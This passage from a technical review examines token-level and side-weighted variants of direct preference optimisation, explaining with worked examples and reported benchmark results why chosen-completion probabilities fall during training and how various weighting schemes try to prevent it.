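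Their objective asks for the best next token at each position, assuming that the reference model writes the rest. The solution multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the expected reward after that token. Its partition function depends on the text so far, so it doesn't cancel between two different completions. Zeng and colleagues remove it by subtracting, at each position, the average of $Q$ over the reference model's tokens. This cancels the partition function but leaves a KL divergence behind. The margin of their first version, TDPO₁, is

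$$m_{\text{TDPO}_1} = m + \beta\,\big(D_w - D_l\big), \qquad D = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Training can now raise the margin by keeping the trained model close to the reference model along the rejected completion, or by moving it away along the chosen one. The KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty.

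This objective has a slightly different optimum from DPO's. In the toy prompt with $\beta = 1$, it uses the reference model's average reward after B, which is 1.4, while DPO uses the soft average of 1.523. The optimal probabilities of A, BC and BD are 0.198, 0.285 and 0.517, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 under DPO.

Li and colleagues describe TDPO as implicit token weighting, and the gradient shows what that could mean. DPO pushes up a chosen token's raw score, which the softmax turns into a probability, in proportion to one minus the token's probability under the policy. TDPO₁ uses the token's probability under the reference model instead. If that probability is 0.1 and the policy has already raised it to 0.9, DPO's push has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.1, apart from the common factor, while TDPO₁'s is still 0.9. On the rejected side, DPO raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion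 to the policy's current probabilities, so the alternatives that are already most likely get the largest increases. TDPO₁ uses the reference model's probabilities here too. The two losses have the same gradient at the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical.

Computing a KL divergence requires more storage than two sums per pair, because it needs the reference model's probability for every possible next token, so in practice the reference model has to run throughout training.

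The results so far give little reason to choose TDPO over DPO. Zhu and colleagues compared the two on three instruction-tuned models in four set-ups, and TDPO's raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard were always within one point of DPO's. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, TDPO did far worse than DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 41.0% on ArenaHard against 54.0%. That study took DPO's settings from an earlier hyperparameter search but had no such search to draw on for TDPO, so poor tuning may explain much of the gap.

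## Weighting chosen and rejected completions differently

The simplest scheme gives every token in a completion the same weight, but uses different weights for the chosen and rejected completions. These weights set the balance between raising the probability of the chosen completion and lowering that of the rejected one, which matters because DPO often lowers both.

### One multiplier for each side

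Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the summed log-ratios of the chosen and rejected completions, and give each its own multiplier:

$$m = \beta\,\big(\omega_w h_w - \omega_l h_l\big).$$

This is the general weighted loss with one weight, $\omega_w$, for all chosen tokens and another, $\omega_l$, for all rejected tokens. Each chosen token has the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\omega_w$ and each rejected token has $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\omega_l$. Multiplying both weights by the same number only rescales $\beta$, so the only new choice is the ratio of the weights.

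If $\omega_l = 0$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\omega_w h_w)$ and the rejected completion has no effect on training. This resembles SFT on the chosen completion, except that the gradient shrinks as that completion becomes more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\omega_w = 1$, the gradient coefficient on each chosen token starts at 0.050 and drops to 0.012 once the completion is $e^{20}$ times more likely than under the reference model. Under SFT on summed log-probabilities, the coefficient would stay at 1.

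If $\omega_w = 0$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta\omega_l h_l)$ and training only suppresses the rejected completion. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) gives this loss, up to a constant factor, under the name negative preference optimisation (NPO). Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for unlearning, where developers want a model to stop producing certain text. The gradient shrinks here too as training succeeds, but the rejected completion's log-probability can keep falling without limit, whereas a chosen completion with a reference log-probability of −120 can gain at most 120, because no probability exceeds one. The loss also contains no information about what the policy should write instead.

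Suppression can still be useful as a supplement to DPO. Sun adds a penalty that suppresses a third text, the answer the reference model writes when it always picks its most likely token. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected completion a higher probability than the chosen one. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the NPO penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.8% to 43.9%, and a length-normalised penalty without a reference model raised it to 46.4%.

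If the chosen and rejected completions have unequal multipliers, the loss no longer corresponds to the penalised objective. A completion that is chosen in one comparison and rejected in another would have two different implicit rewards, so the loss can't be derived from a single reward function.

### Tokens common to both completions

When both completions open with the same words, summed DPO pushes those words up and down equally. With side multipliers, the net coefficient on a shared opening token is

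$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(\omega_w - \omega_l).$$

At the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\omega_w = 1$ and $\omega_l = 0.5$, the coefficient is +0.050 for a token found only in the chosen completion, −0.025 for one found only in the rejected completion, and +0.025 for a shared opening token. Raising $\omega_l$ to 1.5 changes the shared token's coefficient to −0.025.

Giving the rejected completion a smaller multiplier than the chosen one trains the policy to repeat their shared opening, even if the opening didn't affect the judge's choice. If 20 shared tokens each gain 0.1 in log-probability, both log-ratios rise by 2 and the margin rises by 0.1. Length normalisation also disrupts the cancellation between the chosen and rejected pushes on shared tokens, making their net coefficient proportional to $\omega_w/T_w - \omega_l/T_l$. For a pair with 200 chosen and 50 rejected tokens, the pushes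 cancel only at $\omega_l = 0.25\,\omega_w$, which turns the loss back into summed DPO with a smaller $\beta$.

When a word appears in both completions after they diverge, the text before it differs, so the gradient that raises its probability in the chosen completion doesn't exactly cancel the one that lowers it in the rejected completion. Both gradients still update the same parameters, which is one way that suppressing a rejected completion can also make the chosen one less likely.

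### Why both probabilities can fall

Let $d = h_w - h_l$ be the difference between the log-ratios and $u = (h_w + h_l)/2$ the movement they share. Then

$$m = \beta\left[\frac{\omega_w + \omega_l}{2}\,d + (\omega_w - \omega_l)\,u\right].$$

With equal multipliers, the second term disappears and the loss depends only on the difference. As long as that difference stays the same, the policy can make both completions less likely by any amount without changing the loss. The table shows four policies with $d = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

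| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Loss, multipliers 1 and 1 | Loss, multipliers 1 and 0.5 | Loss, multipliers 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 0 | −20 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| −20 | −40 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| −100 | −120 | 0.127 | 4.018 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the chosen completion is $e^{100}$ times less likely than under the reference model, yet ordinary DPO has the same loss as in the first row. When both completions become less likely by the same factor, halving the rejected multiplier raises the loss, and halving the chosen multiplier lowers it.

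The table shows that both can fall, but it doesn't explain why training would go that way. For that, consider one small step of plain gradient descent. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two completions' log-probabilities. Apart from a common positive factor, the step changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta_w = \omega_w \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \omega_l\, g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = \omega_w\, g_w\!\cdot g_l - \omega_l \lVert g_l\rVert^2.$$

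The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far a change that helps one completion also helps the other. Suppose that $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their inner product is 1.6:

| Chosen multiplier | Rejected multiplier | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
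| 0 | 1 | −1.6 | −4.0 | +2.4 |

When the chosen and rejected terms have equal multipliers, the chosen completion loses probability, because lowering the rejected completion's probability also lowers the chosen one's, by more than the chosen term raises it. Halving the rejected multiplier makes the chosen completion gain probability instead. Removing the rejected term altogether raises the rejected completion's probability more than the chosen one's, so the policy gets worse at distinguishing them.

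In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) give another reason why suppressing the rejected completion comes to dominate. They show that the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected completion's probability is larger in size than the derivative for the chosen completion by the factor $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows as training succeeds. Like the similar argument about length by Liu, Bai and colleagues, this one uses derivatives with respect to raw probabilities, whereas the coefficients on the two log-probabilities stay equal in size throughout training.

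The softmax gives a better explanation, because a token's log-probability is more sensitive to its raw score when the token is unlikely. As chosen tokens become likely and rejected ones unlikely, $g_l$ therefore tends to become large compared with $g_w$, as in the table.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small network to choose among ten responses to four prompts. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and later declined, while two responses absent from the preference data became more likely. The network saw the same few pairs for 500 epochs, so these changes are larger than they would be in an ordinary run of one to three epochs.

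Their experiments with Baichuan2 models on mathematics suggest that the source of the completions matters. The 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32.2% of problems before DPO and on 37.1% after training on pairs of its own completions. The score fell to 28.3% when the rejected answers came from another model, and to 26.8% when both answers came from elsewhere. One possible explanation is that completions from other sources are already very unlikely under the policy, so suppressing them further mostly causes side effects. The evidence is thin, because on the 33-billion-parameter model the worst of the four mixtures scored only 0.3 points below the starting model.

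Yan and colleagues then tried separate coefficients for the chosen and rejected completions, in a method called Flex-DPO. On a poem-writing task, they fixed the chosen coefficient at 0.1 and lowered the rejected one. Once the rejected coefficient fell below about 0.08, or 0.8 times the chosen one, further reductions no longer consistently improved the poems. They suggest that the policy was becoming more like one trained with SFT.

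### Where the lost probability goes

A policy's probabilities over all possible answers add up to one, so if the chosen and rejected completions both become less likely, other answers become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues, in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025), named the fall in chosen probability "likelihood displacement" and studied where the probability goes. They traced the worst cases to pairs whose completions have similar internal representations, and proposed a score, CHES, for finding and filtering out such pairs. The gradient calculation above suggests an explanation, since the inner product of the two gradients is large when the model represents the completions in nearly the same way.

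Displacement was catastrophic in their experiments on refusals. Suppose that a prompt asks for something harmful, and the policy writes a polite refusal with probability 0.5, a curt refusal with probability 0.3 and a harmful answer with probability 0.2. A labeller prefers the polite refusal to the curt one. Training could change these probabilities to 0.69, 0.11 and 0.20, or to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. The DPO loss is nearly the same in both cases, because the polite refusal is about six times as likely as the curt one. But the first policy refuses 80% of the time and the second only 35%, even though both completions in the pair were safe and nothing in the data favoured the harmful answer.

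Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), describe a more specific pattern, which they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a token, the probability it loses tends to collect on whichever token was already most likely at that position. This follows from the softmax. A step of size $\eta$ against token $i$ lowers its raw score by $\eta(1 - p_i)$ and raises the score of every other token $j$ by $\eta p_j$, so the leading token gets the largest boost. With $\eta = 2$ and four possible tokens, one step against the last of them has this effect:

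| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.600 | 0.756 |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.207 |
| Third | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Rejected | 0.020 | 0.001 |

The third token loses more than half of its probability, although training never pushed it down directly. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, because it then has little probability to lose and most of the leading token's gain comes from the remaining tokens.

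Squeezing doesn't happen under equal multipliers at the first token where two completions differ. If the third token were the chosen one, the upward push on it would cancel the boosts to the first two tokens, so the chosen token's raw score would rise by $\eta$ and the rejected token's would fall by $\eta$. Squeezing needs positions without that upward push. Later in the rejected completion, every token follows text that the chosen completion doesn't contain, so the full effect appears there and can spread to other text through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland demonstrated squeezing for single tokens in Pythia and Qwen models, but it is less certain how far it explains changes in whole answers.

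### A study with a retention term

Razin and colleagues suggest adding an SFT loss on the chosen completion. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* tests what happens to a model's other abilities under such a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m_{\text{LN}}) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad \beta = 0.5,\; \lambda = 0.5.$$

The second term, the retention term, effectively makes the multipliers increasingly unequal during training. At the start, the preference loss gives each side a coefficient of 0.25 and the retention term adds 0.5 to the chosen side, so the ratio is three to one. At a margin of 2, the preference loss contributes only 0.06 per side, and the retention term supplies nearly all of the chosen side's coefficient.

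The study trained Qwen3.5-4B with eight random seeds on 549 pairs about company filings. These included the tool-call pairs described earlier and style pairs, which compared long analytical answers with shortened versions without numbers or dates. The study tested the model on three tasks of 160 items each. It counted a task as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals across seeds and across items both lay entirely within five points of the starting score, and at least seven seeds also scored within five points of it. The analysis plan was fixed before six of the eight seeds had run.

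| Task | Required output | Before, % | After, % | Change, points | Preserved? | Change in log-probability per token of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date as JSON | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | yes | −0.15 |
| Tool call | Function name and arguments as JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | not shown | −1.04 |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | no | −1.47 |

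The margin reached about 7, and suppression of the rejected completions accounted for at least 96% of it at every checkpoint. The chosen completions stayed close to their reference probabilities, while the average log-ratio of the rejected ones fell to about −14 per token, which corresponds to a drop in probability by a factor of more than a million. These figures come from the compressed 4-bit version of the model used in training. When the same adapters ran on the uncompressed weights, the average log-ratio was about −5.9, a factor of roughly 375, and the margin was about 3, with almost all of it still due to suppression.

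On the routing task, accuracy had dropped by 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 steps. When the margin was around 3, the model answered almost 20% of routing questions with labels it had invented, such as one that combined "total revenues" with a quarter. Invented labels later became less common, but the share of valid but wrong labels rose from 15% at step 20 to 26% at the end. Final scores ranged from 49% to 77% across seeds. Extraction seemed to collapse to 62% at the same point, but the average was 99% once the scorer accepted "1" as equivalent to "Item 1".

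The study does not establish that suppression caused the damage, because it has no control run without the retention term. The 96% figure describes where the margin came from, and the retention term helps to explain it by holding the chosen side steady. The term might also have caused some of the damage, since most of the chosen completions are analytical answers of around 200 words. An SFT loss on them trains the model towards long prose, while routing requires a bare label. Separating these causes would require a run with $\lambda = 0$ and another with only the SFT loss. The results also come from one small model, adapters on a quarter of its layers, synthetic pairs that are easy to tell apart, and three tasks, none of which involves refusals.

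### Protecting useful tokens in rejected answers

A rejected answer usually contains correct steps and sensible formatting that the policy should keep. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, keep the chosen multiplier at one and give each rejected token a weight that depends on its gradient. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability, $g_{\text{pair}}$ a gradient direction for the chosen completion in the same pair, and $g_{\text{all}}$ the average of those directions over the dataset. The weight is

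$$s_t = \max\big(g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}},\; g_t \cdot g_{\text{all}}\big), \qquad \omega_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens of the same rejected completion. If lowering a token would also lower chosen text, $s_t$ is large and the weight is small. This targets the inner product that made the chosen completion fall in the earlier example. When building $g_{\text{pair}}$, the method gives more weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, because a few surprising tokens would otherwise dominate the direction.

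Calculating these gradients for all seven billion parameters would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues measure them in a small adapter that they never train. They calculate the weights once, before DPO starts. This took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. In one chemistry example, the word "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong.

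The fraction in GAW-PO's formula lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Dutulescu and colleagues say that tokens conflicting with the chosen text keep weights close to 1, but the formula doesn't allow this. A token with no alignment gets 0.5, and the average weight is 0.489. GAW-PO therefore applies a multiplier of about one half to the rejected completion and redistributes the penalty among its tokens.

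On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, with about 209,000 preference pairs and $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, 0.97 points above DPO. Two benchmarks account for almost three quarters of that gain, and GAW-PO scored 3.5 points below DPO on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison is also uneven because GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO used $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

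The tests at low $\beta$ are more convincing, since they use the same learning rate for both. DPO did best at about $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all of its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average there, 47.82, which was also higher than DPO's best anywhere in the sweep. Two controls at $\beta = 0.002$ separate the effects of the smaller total weight and of its distribution:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) |
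|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aligned | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 on every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

The middle row is plain DPO with a rejected multiplier of 0.489. This change alone prevented the collapse and accounts for most of the improvement over DPO at this $\beta$. Choosing the tokens by gradient added another 2.09 points, just over half of which came from HumanEval+. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and none of the benchmarks measures open-ended answers or refusals.

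### Three ways to hold up the chosen probability

Side multipliers change the balance between the chosen and rejected completions inside the margin. Developers can also add a term that depends directly on the completions' probabilities. The simplest is the retention term, which has a constant coefficient. It keeps raising the chosen completion's probability even if that probability hasn't fallen, so it also trains the policy to imitate that completion. This helps when the chosen text is better than what the policy writes and hurts when it is worse.

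Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), proposed a penalty that applies only when the chosen completion has become less likely than under the reference model. They subtract it inside the margin:

$$m = \beta\,\big(h_w - h_l - \lambda\max(0, -h_w)\big).$$

This multiplies the chosen log-ratio $h_w$ by $1 + \lambda$ while it is negative and by 1 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a chosen log-ratio of −20 and a rejected log-ratio of −40 give a margin of 0 instead of 2, so the pair keeps its full initial gradient weight. The method is usually called DPO-Positive or DPOP, a name Sun also uses for the unrelated penalty on the reference model's own answers.

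The penalty that Im and colleagues add to length-normalised DPO depends on the sum of the two completions' length-normalised probabilities. Suppose both start with a typical token probability of 0.4, for a total of 0.8. If the rejected one falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero only when the chosen one rises to 0.7. Until then, the penalty pushes both completions up in proportion to their current probabilities, so with the chosen one still at 0.4, 80% of the push goes to it. If the total rises above 0.8, the penalty pushes both down, which neither of the other methods does.

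The table adds the retention term and Pal and colleagues' penalty to the earlier comparison by Im and colleagues on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the change in average score across seven general benchmarks.

| Loss | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7; −2.8 | 21.7; −3.3 | 9.0; −1.6 |
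| DPO with retention term | 20.1; +3.9 | 4.1; +0.5 | 2.7; −4.9 |
| Pal and colleagues' penalty | 18.2; +0.8 | 15.9; +1.4 | 4.4; +1.3 |
| Penalty on total probability | 25.5; −1.0 | 25.0; +3.0 | 9.9; +0.7 |

Pal and colleagues' penalty protected general abilities on all three models but left the win rate at or below its starting value, so it may have blocked most of the learning. The retention term's 4.1% on Llama should be read with caution because the paper gives two different AlpacaEval 1 win rates for that method and model, 76.4% in one table and 93.5% in another. The paper also lists no search settings for the retention term or for Pal and colleagues' penalty, so the table can't establish a general ranking.

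The study's more lasting contribution may be its analysis of individual tokens. After DPO on Llama, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a completion was typically around −10. In a rough calculation from the published totals for Mistral, about 4.9% of tokens had log-ratios below −2. These outliers account for roughly two thirds of the net fall in log-probability, while the log-probability of the other tokens fell by only 0.10 on average. More than half of the outliers were fragments of words, and the most frequent individual tokens among them were full stops, line breaks and "the".

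Im and colleagues conclude that this is how DPO can improve answers while making the chosen ones less likely. A policy that strongly prefers a comma where the chosen answer has a full stop gives that answer a very low probability without writing any worse. The explanation is plausible, although a token's type doesn't show whether the token mattered in its context.

They also argue that their penalty works mainly through such unlikely tokens, because its gradient divides by each token's probability. But this division cancels when the softmax is differentiated, so the gradient on a token's own logit is only about twice as large at a probability of $10^{-7}$ as at 0.5, not millions of times as large. On Llama, the penalised loss made the lowest log-ratios much less extreme. On Mistral they became more extreme, with a minimum of −40 against −23 under DPO, and the average token also fell further.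 The penalised runs used a higher learning rate, which may explain the Mistral result, but the result still shows that the penalty doesn't reliably prevent displacement.

### When a fall is harmless

A chosen completion is only better than the rejected one in its pair, so the optimal policy may well lower its probability. In the toy prompt from the derivation, BC has a higher reward than A and would usually be preferred to it. Yet the optimal policy lowers BC's probability from 0.300 to 0.292, because BD has an even higher reward.

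Some fall in the probability of the chosen completions is unavoidable when they are typical of the reference model. The average log-ratio over samples from the reference model is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. After SFT on the chosen completions, the reference model tends to generate similar text, so *From r to Q* predicts that the probability of the chosen completions will decrease under DPO.

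Razin and colleagues likewise don't regard displacement as a problem in itself. They consider it harmless if the probability moves to answers that are better or mean the same, but dangerous if it moves to answers with the opposite meaning. In the extraction task of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the log-probability of correct answers fell by 0.15 per token, while that of versions with the wrong company or section fell by about 0.40, so the correct answers became more likely relative to those errors.

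How far the log-probability of the chosen text falls is a poor guide to how much accuracy drops. Correct tool calls lost 1.04 per token and accuracy dropped by 3.5 points, while correct routing labels lost 1.47 per token and accuracy dropped by 30 points. When a model always writes its most likely token, a lower probability changes the output only if another token becomes more likely than the right one. Developers therefore have to sample new answers to find out what has replaced the chosen text. After training on refusals, they have to count how often the model still refuses harmful requests that were not in the training data.

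## Where token weights come from and how well they work

The weighted loss accepts any non-negative weights, so each token-weighting method is mainly a way of choosing them. Preference pairs don't record which tokens decided the judge's choice, so the methods estimate each token's importance from other models, position, similarity between the completions, attention or statistics gathered during training.

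### One wrong digit

Suppose a prompt asks how many pens are in 7 boxes of 8. The chosen answer is "7 × 8 = 56 pens." and the rejected one is "7 × 8 = 54 pens." If every digit, symbol and word is a token, each answer has eight tokens and only the sixth differs.

Summed DPO does quite well on this pair. The pushes on the first five tokens cancel, and the "4" gets a full downward push. However, so do "pens" and the full stop, although nothing is wrong with them. Ideally, only the two digits would get any weight. In most datasets the two answers also differ in wording, so far fewer of the pushes cancel and the choice of weights matters more.

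Some methods score a token's merit (how good it is), and others score its relevance (how much it matters). Suppose the chosen completion has the correct digit "6" where the rejected one has "4". The "6" has high merit and the "4" has low merit, so a method that uses merit must give large weights to high scores in the chosen completion and to low scores in the rejected one. Both digits are highly relevant, so a method that uses relevance can give large weights to high scores in both completions. But a relevance score doesn't distinguish good tokens from bad ones, so if a rejected answer contains a correct and important step, the weighting makes training lower that step's probability more strongly.

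### Contrasts between two models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate merit by comparing a model $\pi_+$ that favours good answers with a model $\pi_-$ that favours bad ones. (They are a different team from the Liu and Bai behind LD-DPO.) The weight of a token is

$$\omega_t = \exp\big(\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}(s_t,\,-0.5,\,1.5)\big), \qquad s_t = \log\frac{\pi_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

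where $\mu$ is 1 for chosen tokens and −1 for rejected ones. The clamp replaces any score outside the range −0.5 to 1.5 with the nearer limit.

Suppose $\pi_+$ gives the wrong "4" a probability of 0.02 and $\pi_-$ gives it 0.20. The score is −2.3, which the clamp raises to −0.5, so the weight is $e^{0.5} = 1.65$. Under the rule for chosen tokens, the weight would be 0.61, less than the weight of 1 for a token to which both models give the same probability. If the models give the correct "6" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, its weight is 1.5.

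The clamp allows weights up to 4.48 for chosen tokens but only 1.65 for rejected ones, so even a glaring error gets less than twice the weight of a neutral token. TIS-DPO can therefore also act as a side multiplier that favours the chosen completion, which on its own can keep the chosen probability from falling. TIS-DPO also weights chosen and rejected tokens by opposite rules, so shared openings don't cancel. If the "=" in both answers has a score of 0.2, its weight is 1.22 in the chosen answer and 0.82 in the rejected one, so training raises its probability.

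Liu and colleagues justify the weights by imagining an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward. They derive an upper bound on the chance that a chosen completion has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. The bound rises as token rewards vary more, but because it is only an upper bound, more variation doesn't necessarily mean more mislabelled pairs. They also claim that a larger gap in average reward means more noise, but in their formula a larger gap lowers the bound.

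The paper tries three ways of building the two models. The one that needs the least compute prompts the same model to be harmless and then to be harmful. Another fine-tunes one copy on chosen completions and a second copy on rejected ones. The one that needs the most compute runs DPO twice, once with the labels as given and once with the labels swapped. Llama 2 7B was then trained with each set of weights. The safety classifier Llama Guard judged whether the answers were safe, and GPT-4 compared them with answers from a model trained with DPO.

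| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, safe | PKU-SafeRLHF, wins against DPO | Anthropic HH, safe | Anthropic HH, wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | – | 56.7% | – |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9% | 49.4% | 55.9% | 52.4% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned pair | 89.6% | 66.7% | 81.4% | 69.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained pair | 96.7% | 79.3% | 92.6% | 83.8% |

The two trained versions show very large gains, but some results look like copying errors. Apart from the win rates, all eight scores for the prompted version on Llama 2 are identical to those for TDPO. On HH, both trained versions also have exactly the same safety percentages on Mistral-7B as on Llama 2.

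The ablation on PKU-SafeRLHF is weaker evidence for the estimated weights than it seems. Setting every weight to 1 lowered the share of safe answers to 74.9%, about the same as DPO. Random weights lowered it to 21%, but Liu and colleagues say they drew these between the clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they used the draws directly as weights, about a quarter were negative, and training pushed the probabilities of those tokens in the wrong direction. A fairer control would shuffle the estimated weights within each completion.

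TIS-DPO also includes a weighted KL term like TDPO's, and removing it lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The prompted version did much better on data the model wrote itself, with 68.3% safe answers against DPO's 49.8%. Contrasting prompts therefore seem to work better when the model is scoring text like its own.

Liu and colleagues also report that the chosen reward on Reddit summaries rose under TIS-DPO and fell under DPO. But the TIS-DPO reward multiplies each log-ratio by its weight, so it can rise even if the chosen completion becomes less likely.

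SePO, the token-selection method, uses a similar contrast. It trains an "oracle" model with DPO on part of the data and scores each token by the oracle's log-ratio against a reference model. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the chosen completion and the lowest-scoring ones in the rejected completion. The final training loss uses only these tokens and has no reference model. The oracle can be smaller than the policy, which reduces the compute needed.

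If the oracle can multiply correctly, SePO should select the "4". But if SePO keeps 30% of the tokens, it selects about two of the eight here, and 90 in a 300-token solution with the same single error. If the oracle fails to detect the error, SePO does not train directly on the digit.

Lin and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics in *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024). Their method, cDPO, fine-tunes one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then uses the contrast to find the tokens in incorrect solutions that led to the wrong answer. This is close to our example, and it needs a large supply of solutions with known answers. (Papers on noisy labels also use the name cDPO for Conservative DPO, which is unrelated.)

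### A token-level reward

TGDPO takes each token's implicit reward, $\hat r_t$, from a complete DPO run. A second run then weights each chosen token by $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ and each rejected token by $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$. If the first run gave the rejected "4" a reward of −2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, its weight is 2.

Training on pairs doesn't determine how credit is divided among the tokens, so the result depends on how the first run happened to divide it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that DPO's token rewards can favour punctuation and line breaks. In our example, the reward might fall on the full stop after "pens", and the second run would then reinforce the mistake.

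In four set-ups that Zhao and colleagues report, with models of two to eight billion parameters, TGDPO's raw win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points above DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 points above it on Arena-Hard. These gains are modest and require an extra DPO run.

### Position and similarity

D²PO, the position-decay method, needs no model to set its weights. It gives early tokens more weight on the grounds that they shape the rest of the answer.

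With $\gamma = 0.98$, the sixth token in our example has a weight of 0.90, so the decay hardly affects it. If the wrong digit were the 250th token of a long solution, its weight would be 0.0065 and it would have almost no effect on training. Errors in mathematics and code often appear late, so the method is better suited to answers whose quality depends on the opening than to long calculations.

OTPO compares the two completions with each other. It represents every token by the model's hidden state, its internal vector at that position, and treats the distance between two states as the cost of matching them. An optimal-transport solver then finds a plan $\Gamma$ that matches chosen tokens with rejected ones at a low total cost. The weights are the sums of the plan's rows and columns:

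$$\omega_{w,i} = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}, \qquad \omega_{l,j} = \sum_i \Gamma_{ij}.$$

The solver may match some tokens more than others, so tokens with a close counterpart get larger weights. The "4" and "6" follow the same text and are both digits, so they probably match well. But the shared opening matches perfectly, so it may get much of the weight even though its tokens' effects on training cancel. The method is more likely to fail when the rejected solution makes an error in a step that the chosen one doesn't contain, because that error has no close counterpart and gets little weight.

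*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* tested OTPO with its published settings and found mixed results. Starting from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, OTPO beat DPO by 7.8 points on ArenaHard but had a lower raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (14.4% against DPO's 17.7%). Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OTPO was 2.2 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate but 1.4 points behind on ArenaHard.

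### Attention while judging the pair

AttentionPO prompts the starting model to choose the better of the two completions, without the preference label, by answering with a single token, "A" or "B". A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and each earlier token has a numerical share of that attention. AttentionPO takes these shares from the last layer at the position of the answer. It averages them over the layer's attention heads and over both orders of the completions, then rescales them to average one in each completion.

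Models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token, whatever it is. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first token of a response received 8.25% of the attention. AttentionPO corrects for this by resetting that token's weight to the average.

If the model evaluates our pair by comparing the results, both digits should get large weights. But attention can also go to "=" or "pens", and nothing directs a model that can't multiply to the right digit. The most heavily weighted tokens in the training data included "Yes", "No", "True" and, for the instruction-tuned model, "doesn". This is only somewhat encouraging because the ranking used each token's share of its response, which is larger in short responses. Words such as "Yes" and "True" may rank highly partly because they often make up most of a short answer.

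The table below gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and raw win rates on ArenaHard. "Swapped attention" means that each starting model trained with the other's attention weights.

| Method | SFT start, AlpacaEval 2 | SFT start, ArenaHard | Instruct start, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct start, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
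| AttentionPO | 21.6 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 52.1 |
| AttentionPO, swapped attention | 27.0 | 58.2 | 48.5 | 45.7 |

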